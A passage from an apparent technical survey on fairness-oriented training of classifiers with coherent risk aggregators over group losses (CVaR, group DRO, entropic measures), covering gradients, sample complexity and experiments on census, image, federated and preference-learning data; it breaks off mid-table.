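Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, first tested their approach on handwritten digits, treating each digit as a unit. They used three digits with 1,000 images each, gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and kept the test images clean. The baseline was a standard linear classifier that minimises the average loss. Over 100 runs, adding 0.35 times the semideviation within each digit lowered the average test loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the digit. With ten digits, 150 images of each and 90% of the pixels missing, a multiple of 0.05 lowered it by 36% to 42%. On six digits with missing pixels, however, large multiples, which make the classifier more cautious, gave worse results than the baseline.

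These tests averaged the digits' scores. A separate test used a semideviation across digits as well. It compared models by F1 score, which combines the fraction of true cases found with the fraction of flagged cases that are correct, and is at best 1. The new model's average F1 score was 0.730, against 0.698 for the best of four models that averaged the digits, and it had the highest score in all 30 runs. This gain is surprisingly large, because the semideviation across digits was multiplied by only 0.05, which barely changes the objective. Another difference between the models may explain part of the gain.

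To test fairness, Dentcheva and Tian used a survey of 1,885 people to predict whether someone had used a drug in the past year. The groups were men and women, and they flipped the recorded gender of 20% of the people in the training and validation data. They measured fairness by the equal-opportunity ratio, which is the lowest true positive rate of any group divided by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. A true positive rate is the fraction of actual positive cases that a model finds.

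| Method, 20 runs | F1 | Equal-opportunity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dentcheva and Tian | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Robust classifier with fairness constraints | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.815 | 0.788 |

The method clearly improves on the ordinary classifier. Its lead over the other fair method is less than half a standard deviation, and the researchers acknowledge that the results overlap.

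### Incomes and health insurance

In the larger 2026 experiments, Dentcheva and Tian drew 20,000 people from the Adult census dataset in each of 100 runs and predicted who earns more than $50,000. The groups were either the two sexes or three racial categories with shares of 85%, 10% and 5%. They compared their method with an ordinary linear classifier and several fair ones. For each fair baseline, they reported the best result from a range of settings, but they used fixed settings for their own method. They also ran a statistical test for differences in true positive rates between groups, which a perfectly fair classifier should fail in about 5% of runs.

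| | Ordinary | Dentcheva and Tian | Covariance limit | Equal-opportunity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: ratio, correct records | 0.833 | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.939 |
| Sex: ratio, 20% flipped | 0.833 | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| Sex: failed tests, correct records | 76% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Sex: failed tests, 20% flipped | 76% | 13% | 8% | 33% |
| Race: failed tests, correct records | 54% | 10% | 12% | 16% |
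| Race: failed tests, 20% flipped | 54% | 18% | 14% | 35% |

For sex, the covariance limit, which restricts how closely a classifier's output can track group membership, did about as well as the new method. For race, the new method's ratio was slightly better, at 0.876, compared with 0.743 for the ordinary classifier. The ratio for a fourth fair method, which works only for two groups, fell from 0.927 to 0.905 when some of the recorded sexes were wrong. The new method had the highest F1 score in all four settings, about 0.79, so fairness did not reduce accuracy here.

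The other dataset records who has public health insurance. Dentcheva and Tian trained on Californians and tested in eight states, including California.

| Groups | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, new method | Failed tests, ordinary | Failed tests, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 0.951 | 0.967 | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Race (5) | 0.747 | 0.819 | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Sex and race (10) | 0.565 | 0.665 | 8.0% | 6.4% |

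The new method had the best average ratio in every state. Its F1 score was best in five states but worst in Texas, Florida and Georgia, where fewer people have coverage. In Texas it was 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary classifier.

The failed tests suggest that there was little unfairness to remove, at least between the sexes. With ten groups, some are so small that chance alone can produce a low ratio. Dentcheva and Tian warn that a ratio of 0.85 could be serious in a sample of 10,000 but meaningless in a sample of 50.

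The gains on the income and insurance data came from different levels of the score. On the income data, raising the multiple across groups from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.851 to 0.950 for sex and from 0.764 to 0.839 for race. On the insurance data, raising it had almost no effect. The improvement there came from the multiple across labels, which balances errors on insured people against errors on uninsured people and doesn't target groups.

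One possible explanation is that the new method predicts coverage more often. If this raised two groups' true positive rates from 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.80, the gap would still be 0.10, but the ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.875. Predicting coverage more often would also explain the poor F1 scores in states with low coverage. The true positive rates themselves would settle the question, but the paper's tables give only their ratios and Gini coefficients.

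Dentcheva and Tian also report less inequality within groups, by 3% to 6% on the income data and 10% to 11% on the insurance data. Their index assigns each person a benefit of 0 for a missed positive case, 1 for a correct prediction and 2 for a false alarm. The index can fall without any reduction in errors. If a model misses 20% of people and raises false alarms for 10%, the index is 0.18, but swapping the two percentages lowers it to 0.12.

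### When does each order make sense?

Averaging across groups first suits losses that a common pool can cover. A company that compensates everyone its model harms has to pay the total bill in each scenario, and for Turns that bill is certain. A bank that can move money freely between its branches can likewise cover one branch's losses with money from another.

The people in the groups can't compensate one another in this way. Correct predictions for one district during a flood don't help people in another district where the ambulances arrive late. This is a good reason to assess risk within each group first. It is also often the only option, because a test set may contain one loss for each person and no scenarios that the groups share, so there is no way to tell which losses occur together.

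Averaging within each group before comparing groups favours Turns over Fixed, which seems right if the same people go through many scenarios. If only one scenario will ever happen, Turns still leaves one group with the whole loss, and somebody who objects to that outcome should compare the groups within each scenario first. Groups should also be compared within each scenario first when they depend on each other. If one district's ambulances can cover for another's, Together is much more dangerous than Turns, and assessing each district separately would miss the difference.

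## How is a model trained on such an aggregate, and with how much data?

Once a developer has chosen the groups and the aggregator R, training means finding parameters w that make the score R(L(w)) small. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the coefficients of a linear model, and L(w) is the vector of group losses they produce.

### Linear models and neural networks

If the score R is monotone and convex, and each group loss is a convex function of w, then R(L(w)) is also convex in w, by the argument we used for averaging two models' predictions. Any local minimum is then a global one. The group losses are convex in w for a linear model with squared error, for example.

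Royset notes that a convex score without monotonicity is enough if each loss is a linear function of w plus a constant. A portfolio's loss is linear in the amounts held, so a bank can minimise its mean loss plus two standard deviations without getting stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Squared error isn't linear, which is why the mean plus the standard deviation had a local maximum at the correct prediction.

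A neural network's losses aren't convex in w, so this guarantee is lost, along with a link to ordinary training on a weighted average. When the losses are convex, under mild conditions, the model with the lowest maximum loss also has the lowest weighted average loss for some fixed weighting. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and show that it can fail for other losses. For example, suppose there are only three possible models, with losses on two groups of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the lowest maximum loss. But for any fixed weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted average never yields the third. Convexity would rule this out, because a model halfway between the first two would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups.

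Large networks also often fit every training example, so every group's training loss is zero, and so is every coherent score. The choice of aggregator then makes no difference to the training problem, although the groups' losses on new data may differ widely. Sagawa and colleagues found that minimising the maximum clearly beat minimising the mean only after they kept their networks from fitting the training data perfectly.

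### The gradient

Most training methods take small steps against the gradient, the list of the score's slopes with respect to each parameter. To find it, let q be a worst weighting at w. For any other parameters v,

R(L(v)) ≥ q·L(v) − α(q),

with equality at v = w. The difference between the two sides is therefore smallest at v = w. If R(L(v)) is differentiable there, the gradient of the difference is zero, and since α(q) doesn't depend on v,

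gradient of R(L(w)) = q₁ × gradient of L₁(w) + … + qₙ × gradient of Lₙ(w).

So the gradient of the score is the average of the groups' gradients, weighted by the worst-case weights. This holds even when the group losses aren't convex, so it applies to neural networks too. For model A, the entropic measure at θ = 10 gives the fourth group's gradient a weight of 94.8%, and the maximum gives it all the weight.

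CVaR over the worst half gives that gradient a weight of ½. The first three groups have tied losses, so the other half of the weight can be split among them in any proportion. The score has a kink at this point, so it has no single gradient. *Superquantiles at Work* shows that each split gives a valid subgradient, which, when the score is convex, is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph from below. The paper also states that CVaR is differentiable only if exactly one loss sits at the quantile, but this condition is slightly too strict. With four equal groups and losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the two lower losses are tied at the quantile but have no weight, so the tie does not prevent CVaR from being differentiable.

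### Training with a threshold

Williamson and Menon train on CVaR by using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and minimising over the model and the threshold t together:

t + (1/β) Σ pᵢ max(Lᵢ(w) − t, 0).

In the version they give for a finite sample, every group counts equally. A simple way to minimise the formula is to repeat these steps:

1. Estimate each group's loss, and find the groups whose loss is above t. Let s be their total share.
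2. Move w a small step against 1/β times the sum of pᵢ × gradient of Lᵢ over those groups.
3. Subtract η(1 − s/β) from t, where η is a small step size. This raises t if more than a fraction β of people are above it, and lowers t if fewer are.

For model A, take β = ½, t = 0.20 and η = 0.1. Only the fourth group is above t, so s = ¼. The model moves against half the fourth group's gradient, and t falls to 0.15. The change in t alone lowers the objective from 0.35 to 0.325. If the group losses stay the same, t keeps falling until it is below 0.10. All four groups are then above t, so it rises, twice as fast as it fell. From there, t oscillates around 0.10, and it is below 0.10 in a third of the rounds. The fourth group has a weight of ½ in every round, while the others have ½ each in a third of the rounds and zero in the rest. The average weights are ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙, which is one of the worst-case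 weightings for CVaR.

When the losses are convex, the parameters averaged over T rounds have an expected score within a constant times 1/√T of the best, by a theorem Royset gives for this kind of method.

Royset warns that small batches can leave the model unchanged when CVaR is taken over individual losses and the tail is small, because a batch may contain nobody whose loss exceeds the threshold t. With a tail of β = 5% and ten people per batch, this happens in about 60% of rounds once t is at the right level.

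Small batches also bias the estimate when losses are grouped, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, because the formula averages over each group before taking the maximum. Suppose a group's true error rate is 0.20 and t is 0.25, so the group should contribute nothing. If we estimate its error rate from four examples, there is an 18% chance of seeing two or more errors, and its estimated contribution averages 0.05 instead of zero.

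### Training with group weights

Group DRO, which minimises the maximum group loss, avoids this bias by keeping a list of weights q and updating it gradually. For fixed q, the weighted loss q·L is linear in the group losses, so even a single example per group gives an unbiased estimate. We can view training as a game in which one player picks the model to make q·L small and the other picks q to make it large. In the version that Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, training starts with equal weights and repeats these steps:

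1. Draw one example from every group and compute its loss.
2. Move w a small step against the gradient of the weighted loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), then divide all the weights by their sum.

At the end, the developer uses the average of the parameters over all rounds.

Here is one update of the weights for model A, with η = 1, assuming that the sampled losses equal the group losses:

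| Group | Loss | Old weight | Factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three, each | 0.10 | 0.250 | 1.105 | 0.223 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.649 | 0.332 |

If the losses stayed constant, the fourth group's weight would reach 94.8% after ten rounds, which is its worst-case weight under the entropic measure at θ = 10. In general, T rounds with constant losses give the entropic weights at θ = ηT. In practice, the model improves on the fourth group as its weight grows, so the weight grows more slowly.

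Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which put all the weight on the group with the worst average loss in each round, was unstable in some settings. Their method changes the weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. But it draws only one training example per round, from a group chosen at random. With m groups, the sampled loss must be multiplied by m to keep the estimates unbiased, which makes the weights fluctuate. In the example, the fourth group's weight would rise to 0.71 if that group were drawn and fall to 0.22 otherwise.

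Zhang and colleagues work out how many examples this takes for convex losses. The one-example method is known to get within ε of the lowest possible maximum loss with on the order of m² log m/ε² examples. Drawing one from every group reduces this to m log m/ε², a tenth as many when there are ten groups. Every method needs at least about m/ε². Zhang and colleagues also give a method that draws one example per round without needing the extra examples. It picks the group according to the current weights and takes its update from the theory of bandits, which concerns gamblers who see only the payout of the machine they play.

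Capping the weights turns the same game into training on CVaR. Zhang and colleagues cap each group's weight at 1/k, which trains the model on the average loss of the worst k groups. They recommend this when one unusual group has such a high loss that the maximum would depend on that group alone.

### Smoothing and small batches

Many fast algorithms assume that the score has no kinks. One way to remove them is to subtract a small penalty for weightings far from the actual shares, which makes the worst weighting unique. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses relative entropy as the penalty. For model A, CVaR over the worst half with a penalty of H(q|p)/10 has the unique worst weighting ½, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, and the score falls from 0.300 to 0.286. The smoothed score is a convex risk measure but not a coherent one, so the strength of the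 penalty depends on the unit of loss.

The entropic measure is also a smooth version of the maximum in the same sense. It is at most log(1/p)/θ below the maximum, where p is the share of the worst-off group. With four equal groups, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires θ of about 139. The score then curves so sharply where the largest group losses are nearly equal that training has to take very small steps. Royset describes a third kind of smoothing, which replaces max(x, 0) in the threshold formula with (1/θ) log(1 + exp(θx)). This adds at most 0.69/θ to each term.

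Levy and colleagues also study a simpler way to train on CVaR over individuals, which is to draw a batch of people, compute the CVaR of their losses and follow its gradient. The batch's CVaR is too low on average because it uses the threshold that minimizes the value for that batch, which gives a result no higher than the whole population's best threshold would. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 10%. The true CVaR is 0.95. The CVaR of a batch of ten is its largest loss, which averages 0.909, and the CVaR of a batch of 100 averages 0.946.

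For bounded losses, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most of order 1/√(βn) for a batch of n examples. In their experiments, the bias was negligible with batches as small as ten, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using all the data at every step.

When the list of groups is fixed, noise in the groups' estimated losses tends to raise the risk measure. If each estimate is right on average, convexity makes the measure's average value on the estimates at least as high as its value on the true losses. Small batches therefore make CVaR look too high over groups, although they make it look too low over individuals.

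### How far off can the score be?

For any coherent or convex aggregator, if every group's estimated loss is within ε of its true loss, the estimated score is within ε of the true score. This follows from monotonicity and translation invariance, as it did for a bank's estimated losses. If the estimates are this accurate for every model under consideration, the model with the lowest estimated score has a true score within 2ε of the best, because its score and the best model's can each be off by ε.

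Power means with p ≥ 1 satisfy the same bound because, by subadditivity, adding ε to every loss adds at most ε to the score. The mean plus two standard deviations can violate it. For two equal groups, this score is 1.5x − 0.5y, where x is the higher loss, so overestimating x by 0.01 and underestimating y by 0.01 puts the score off by 0.02.

An error in one group's loss changes a coherent score by at most the error times the largest weight the group can get. If a group is 4% of the population, CVaR over the worst half gives it a weight of at most 8%. An error of 0.10 in its loss then changes the score by at most 0.008, but it can change the maximum group loss by the full 0.10.

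### Ten groups with the same error rate

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 0.20 for each of ten groups, and the developer tests it on 100 examples from each group. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. The highest of ten independent normal variables is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their common mean, so the highest measured rate averages about 0.26.

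| Test examples per group | Mean | CVaR, β = ½ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.262 |
| 400 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| 1,600 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.215 |

The model looks unfair although it treats all the groups alike. Dividing people into more groups makes it look more unfair. With 100 groups of 100 examples, the maximum averages about 0.30.

When groups differ in size, noise can also make the wrong group look worst served. Suppose nine groups have 10,000 test examples each and a true error rate of 0.20, while a tenth has 25 examples and a true rate of 0.15. In about one test out of six, the tenth group will have at least six errors, a rate of 0.24 or more. It will then almost certainly have the highest measured error rate, even though its true rate is the lowest.

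One remedy is to use half the test data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its loss. In the example with ten equal groups, this gives 0.20 on average. The estimate can understate the maximum when the true losses differ, because the group chosen from the first half may not be the worst one.

Another is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the overall mean, and further when the estimate is noisier. If the groups' true error rates have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the sampling error is also 0.04, the best linear estimate moves each measured rate halfway to the mean, so with a mean of 0.20, a rate of 0.26 becomes 0.23. The developer can estimate the true spread by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates. However, shrinkage affects small groups most. A group with 25 examples and a measured error rate of 0.50 would get an estimate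 of only 0.26, which could hide a serious failure.

Training data need a correction in the other direction. A model has already adapted to its training examples, and it can memorise a small group more easily than a large one, so the small group's training loss is usually too low. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' models, accuracy on new data was 15.4 percentage points below training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below for the largest. They therefore minimise

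the largest value of Lᵢ + C/√nᵢ over all groups,

where nᵢ is the number of training examples in group i, and they choose the constant C by testing several values. With C = 1, a group of 100 gets an extra 0.10 and a group of 10,000 gets 0.01. The extra amounts are fixed before training, so the score is still a convex risk measure, like the largest excess over fixed floors but with the sign reversed. If C is too high, small groups gain at the expense of large ones.

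Aichele and colleagues show that an estimator of a coherent measure need not be coherent itself. Scoring each group by its mean loss plus two standard errors, estimated from the group's own losses, isn't even monotone. If a model is wrong on all four examples from a group, the mean is 1 and the estimated standard error is 0, so the group's score is 1. If it gets one of them right, the mean falls to 0.75, but the standard error rises to 0.25 and the score to 1.25.

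### How many examples does a developer need?

Learning theorists study this question as "multi-distribution learning", where each group is a distribution and the goal is usually to keep the highest group loss low. The amount of data needed depends on the number of groups k, the permitted error ε, and the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of examples that the available models can label in every possible way.

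*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) reviews the known results and adds the case of bounded label noise, where one classifier is best for every group but each label may be wrong with some probability below a half. The table uses d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the comparisons are meaningful.

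| Labels | One group | Ten groups together | Ten groups separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some model makes no errors | d/ε = 20,000 | (d + k)/ε = 20,200 | 200,000 |
| Bounded noise | d/ε = 20,000 | d/ε + k/ε² = 24,000 | 200,000 |
| No assumption | d/ε² = 400,000 | (d + k)/ε² = 404,000 | 4,000,000 |

Training for ten groups takes barely more data than training for one because most of the learning is shared. Hanashiro and colleagues use a method that trains one model on an equal mixture of the groups, tests it on each group, and keeps it for those where it does well. If the model's average excess error over the mixture is at most ε, then at most half the groups can have an excess of 2ε or more. Each round therefore settles about half the groups, and the developer repeats the process with the rest.

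The testing takes many examples when labels are noisy, because telling an error rate of 0.25 from one of 0.25 + ε takes about 1/ε² examples. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that each group needs this many unless learning every group separately, at about d/ε examples per group, takes fewer. With 1,000 groups instead of ten, noise raises the total from 40,000 to 420,000 examples. Matching each group's own lowest possible error, when it isn't known in advance, can require a further k√d/ε examples, so minimising regret can need more data than minimising the maximum.

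Choosing which examples to label can save some, but not all, of this effort. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang, 2025) shows that a term of kν/ε² is unavoidable for methods that must return one of the available models, where ν is the lowest maximum error that any of those models achieves. With ν = 0.2 and the numbers in the table, this term is 800 labels.

All these totals assume that the developer can draw more examples from any group as needed. Often the data are fixed, and one group has far fewer examples than the others. Zhang and colleagues, who studied group DRO, give a method for convex losses that uses more examples per round from the larger groups. Its error for a group with nᵢ examples is of order 1/n + 1/√nᵢ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group has 100 examples and the largest has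 10,000, and constants are also ignored, the error is 0.11 for the smallest and 0.02 for the largest. So a small group need not add much to the error of the large ones, but its own error shrinks only if the developer collects more data from it or if what the model learns from other groups also applies to the small one.

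## What have experiments shown?

An aggregator is useful if models trained on it perform better on new data for poorly served groups, without performing unacceptably worse for everyone else. Researchers have tested this on census records, photographs, text and data spread over many mobile devices. Training on the maximum group loss produces the largest measured gains, but giving small groups more weight also produces much of the same improvement.

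### CVaR over men and women

Williamson and Menon trained linear classifiers to minimize the CVaR of two group losses. They used an artificial set of two-dimensional points and the Adult income data, where the groups were men and women. Their loss was the squared hinge, max(1 − yf, 0)², where y is the label, 1 or −1, and f is the classifier's output. They tried nine values of the level, 1 − β, from 0.1 to 0.9, and repeated each test on 100 random splits of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

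The paper measures accuracy by the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on positive and negative cases. It measures unfairness by the gap between the groups' true positive rates. On both datasets, the gap narrowed and the balanced error rose as the level increased. The paper gives these results as curves, without exact figures.

Part of this pattern is a mathematical certainty. For two groups that count equally, CVaR is H − (1 − w)G, where H is the higher group loss, G is the gap and w is the weight on the worse-off group. Suppose model 1 has the lowest score at weight w and model 2 has the lowest score at a larger weight w′. Then

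H₁ − (1 − w)G₁ ≤ H₂ − (1 − w)G₂ and H₂ − (1 − w′)G₂ ≤ H₁ − (1 − w′)G₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives G₂ ≤ G₁, and the second then gives H₂ ≤ H₁. The first inequality implies that the mean loss, H − G/2, is at least as high for model 2. So raising the level cannot widen the gap, increase the worse-off group's loss or lower the average loss. This holds for the training data and the training loss, if we ignore the penalty that keeps the classifier's coefficients small. In the experiment, a similar pattern also appeared on new data and for other measures. But the curves show only the overall error and the gap, so we can't tell whether the worse-off group did better on new data or the better-off group only did worse.

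The nine levels also give fewer than nine distinct aggregators. With two equally weighted groups, CVaR equals the maximum whenever β is ½ or less, so levels 0.5 to 0.9 all give the same objective.

The gap in true positive rates is not the quantity that training minimises. If one group's errors are all missed positives and the other's are all false alarms, this gap can be large even when the groups' error rates are equal. Williamson and Menon acknowledge that the two quantities differ, and report that the gap in the squared hinge loss also narrowed.

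They compared CVaR with a standard support vector machine and a method by Donini and colleagues (2018), which limits the gap between groups among positive cases only. They found CVaR competitive with the Donini method. The evidence is thin because this comparison used only one of the splits. However, the comparison favoured the Donini method, because it measured the gap in true positive rates, which that method targets much more closely than CVaR does.

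A final test used a continuous sensitive feature, the census's estimate of how representative each person is. Almost every person then forms a separate group, so the method becomes CVaR over individuals. The margins yf, which measure how confidently correct the classifier is, varied much less across people at level 0.9 than at level 0.1. This shows that the method runs with a continuous feature, although census weight is not a characteristic anyone would want to protect.

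### Tests that followed Williamson and Menon

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) examined the link between risk measures and fairness on diabetes data, with gender as the protected attribute, and on income data, with race. The training objectives were two spectral measures of individual losses, CVaR and the extremile. The extremile generalises the expected highest loss among several people drawn at random. The fairness metric was demographic parity, which depends on the predictions and not on the losses.

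The experiments were designed to compare training algorithms. The paper's own algorithm, Prospect, was the best or close to the best on both the training objective and parity. But on the income data, ordinary stochastic gradient descent achieved a better parity score even though it ended much further from the lowest possible CVaR. Minimising CVaR better therefore doesn't necessarily improve parity, which is unsurprising because training didn't target parity.

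*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) used CVaR within groups. Its data rank nursery school applications on a five-step scale, and its two groups are families whose finances are "convenient" or "inconvenient". It chose a separate predictor for each group using a statistical upper bound on CVaR, and one of the bounds it tried gave the lowest CVaR for both groups. Losses need to be aggregated across groups only when the groups share a model, and here each group had its own, so lowering one group's loss did not raise the other's.

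Fröhlich and Williamson tested spectral measures on individual losses and on subgroup losses. They report that these measures produce more robust solutions and reduce inequality in the losses. They recommend using individual losses when the relevant groups are unknown or when a regulator forbids decisions based on group membership.

They also argue that a single average describes a model poorly, and they suggest plotting CVaR for every tail fraction instead. To illustrate this, they drew 500 samples each from a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed t-distribution, and kept the non-negative ones as losses. The means were about the same, but the t-distribution's CVaR was far higher in the extreme tail. They prefer this curve to a Lorenz curve, which records only relative shares.

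With two equal groups, a law-invariant coherent score has only one free number, and their theory helps to extend this to groups of unequal size. They define a measure's "fundamental function" φ(t) as its score when a fraction t of people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has 0. If a population has only two different losses, translation invariance and positive homogeneity give

R(L) = lower loss + φ(share with the higher loss) × gap.

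An experiment with two groups tests φ at no more than two points. φ(t) = 2t − t² both for the mean plus the full upper semideviation and for the expected value of the higher loss among two randomly chosen people, so no test on two groups could distinguish these measures, whatever the group sizes.

### Networks that fit every group

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, which minimises the maximum group loss, on three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples and fails for a few:

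- *Waterbirds* has 4,795 training photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 appear in front of land.
- *CelebA* has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, which the network must sort by hair colour. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- *MultiNLI* has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the network must decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second, or neither. Words like "never" usually go with contradictions, but 1,521 pairs contain one although the first sentence implies the second.

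Each combination of the correct answer and the shortcut feature is a group, so the three datasets have four, four and six groups. Only CelebA's groups are groups of people. The table gives test accuracy in percent, so higher is better here.

| Data and training | Mean: average | Mean: worst group | Maximum: average | Maximum: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
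| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard training, every network fitted at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group, so minimizing the maximum group loss could improve the training fit by almost nothing. Sagawa and colleagues write that it brought no improvement in this setting. That is true for CelebA and nearly true for MultiNLI, but their table shows a gain of 17 points in worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds.

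The gains became large once the networks were kept from fitting all the training data, either by penalising large parameters much more heavily than usual or by stopping after a few passes through it. Strong penalties did not help on MultiNLI. Some of the differences within rows overstate the gains, because these restrictions made ordinary training much worse for the worst group. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy under ordinary training fell from 60.0% to 6.7%.

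Weights can be useless without such restrictions, as in a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and is trained on squared error by gradient descent, starting from zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters are always a linear combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits every example exactly. If two did, their difference would be a combination of the inputs whose dot product with each input is zero. Its dot product with itself would then also be zero, so the difference must be zero.

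Group weights change the path training takes, but not this end point, as long as training reaches a perfect fit. This holds even if the weights change every round, as in group DRO. Stopping early leaves the model partway along the path, where the weights still matter. A penalty on the parameters moves the end point to one where the groups' losses trade off against each other.

Neural networks aren't linear, and the Waterbirds result suggests that weights can matter somewhat even when the fit is perfect. But Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weights also had little effect on neural networks without regularisation, the general name for such restrictions.

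### Was it the maximum or the extra weight?

Sagawa and colleagues also compared the maximum with a simpler method that draws training examples from every group equally often. Each blond man in CelebA then counts about 29 times as much as in ordinary training. This is their fairest comparison because they searched over penalties and stopping times separately for each method.

| Test accuracy, % | Ordinary mean | Groups weighted equally | Maximum |
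|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| CelebA, average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Minimizing the maximum group loss instead of the average loss raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The worst group can be so small that even this drop in the average adds more errors than the group's gain removes. Among 10,000 photographs like those in CelebA, about 85 show blond men. If they are the worst-served group under both methods, minimizing the maximum gets about 35 more of their photographs right and about 235 more of the others wrong. Accepting this trade means giving an error on a blond man's photograph nearly seven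 times the weight of an error on anyone else's.

Equal weights achieved almost seven eighths of the maximum's gain on Waterbirds and CelebA. The maximum still did better by 3.4 and 5.6 points, or about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors if we treat the sampling errors as independent. On MultiNLI, equal weights made results for the worst group slightly worse, while the maximum improved them by 11 points. The two methods differed there by about six standard errors. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. The maximum avoids this by moving weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

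Adding C/√nᵢ to each group's loss, where nᵢ is the group's size, allows for overfitting in small groups. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised the worst group's accuracy by only 1.1 points. The adjustment again puts extra emphasis on small groups while keeping the same aggregator. To choose C, the developer needs to know which group each validation example belongs to.

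### One group per user

Federated learning trains a shared model on many devices without moving the data off them. Each device holds one user's data, so each user is a group. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) applies CVaR to the users' losses.

With so many groups, CVaR differs a great deal from both the mean and the maximum. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, one has corrupted data and a loss of 5, 99 have losses of 0.6, and the other 900 have losses of 0.2. The 99 badly served users have little influence on the mean, which is 0.24, and none on the maximum, which is 5. CVaR over the worst 10% is 0.64, and the corrupted user has only 1% of the weight in it.

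*Superquantiles at Work* reports that extensive experiments found this method superior for devices whose data differ widely. It also gives a small regression example in which one user's data follow a different trend from the others'. CVaR over users compromises between the two trends and fits the unusual user better than either the mean or CVaR over individual data points. In this example, the gain over CVaR on data points comes from applying CVaR to users instead.

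*FedeRage* (2026) also uses CVaR as a compromise between the mean and the maximum loss. It is designed to converge even when the devices' local updates pull the shared model in different directions.

### Language models and groups that disagree

Developers often train a language model on people's choices between two answers. In direct preference optimisation, the loss for each choice is −log p, where p is the probability of that choice under the model's implicit reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) averages this loss within each group of people and minimises the highest group loss.

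Groups can prefer opposite answers, which is rare when a prediction is simply right or wrong. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group that always prefers answer *a*, and 20% to a group that always prefers answer *b*. Let *p* be the model's probability that *a* is preferred.

| Aggregator | Best p | Majority loss | Minority loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
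| CVaR, β = ½ | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Using the maximum leaves the model's output undecided, so the minority gains but the majority loses a lot. The paper warns that its objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and it explores a compromise between the worst case and ordinary training. CVaR, or a mixture of the mean and the maximum, would also be a compromise.

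Some losses are unavoidable here too, the same problem that led Mo and colleagues to minimise regret instead of the maximum loss. If a group's members are evenly split, no model can bring that group's loss below log 2, about 0.69. A unanimous group can then have a loss of up to 0.69 without raising the maximum.

The paper also allows the prompt to include the person's group, so the model can answer each group differently and the groups in the table no longer conflict. A model large enough to fit every group's choices would have the same problem Sagawa and colleagues had with images, where there is nothing to trade off between groups in the training losses.

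### Comparisons within the coherent family

All these studies train on coherent scores, since the maximum and a mean with fixed weights are also coherent, but some cover a wider range of these scores than others.

| Study | Losses it aggregates | Aggregators it trains on |
|---|---|---|
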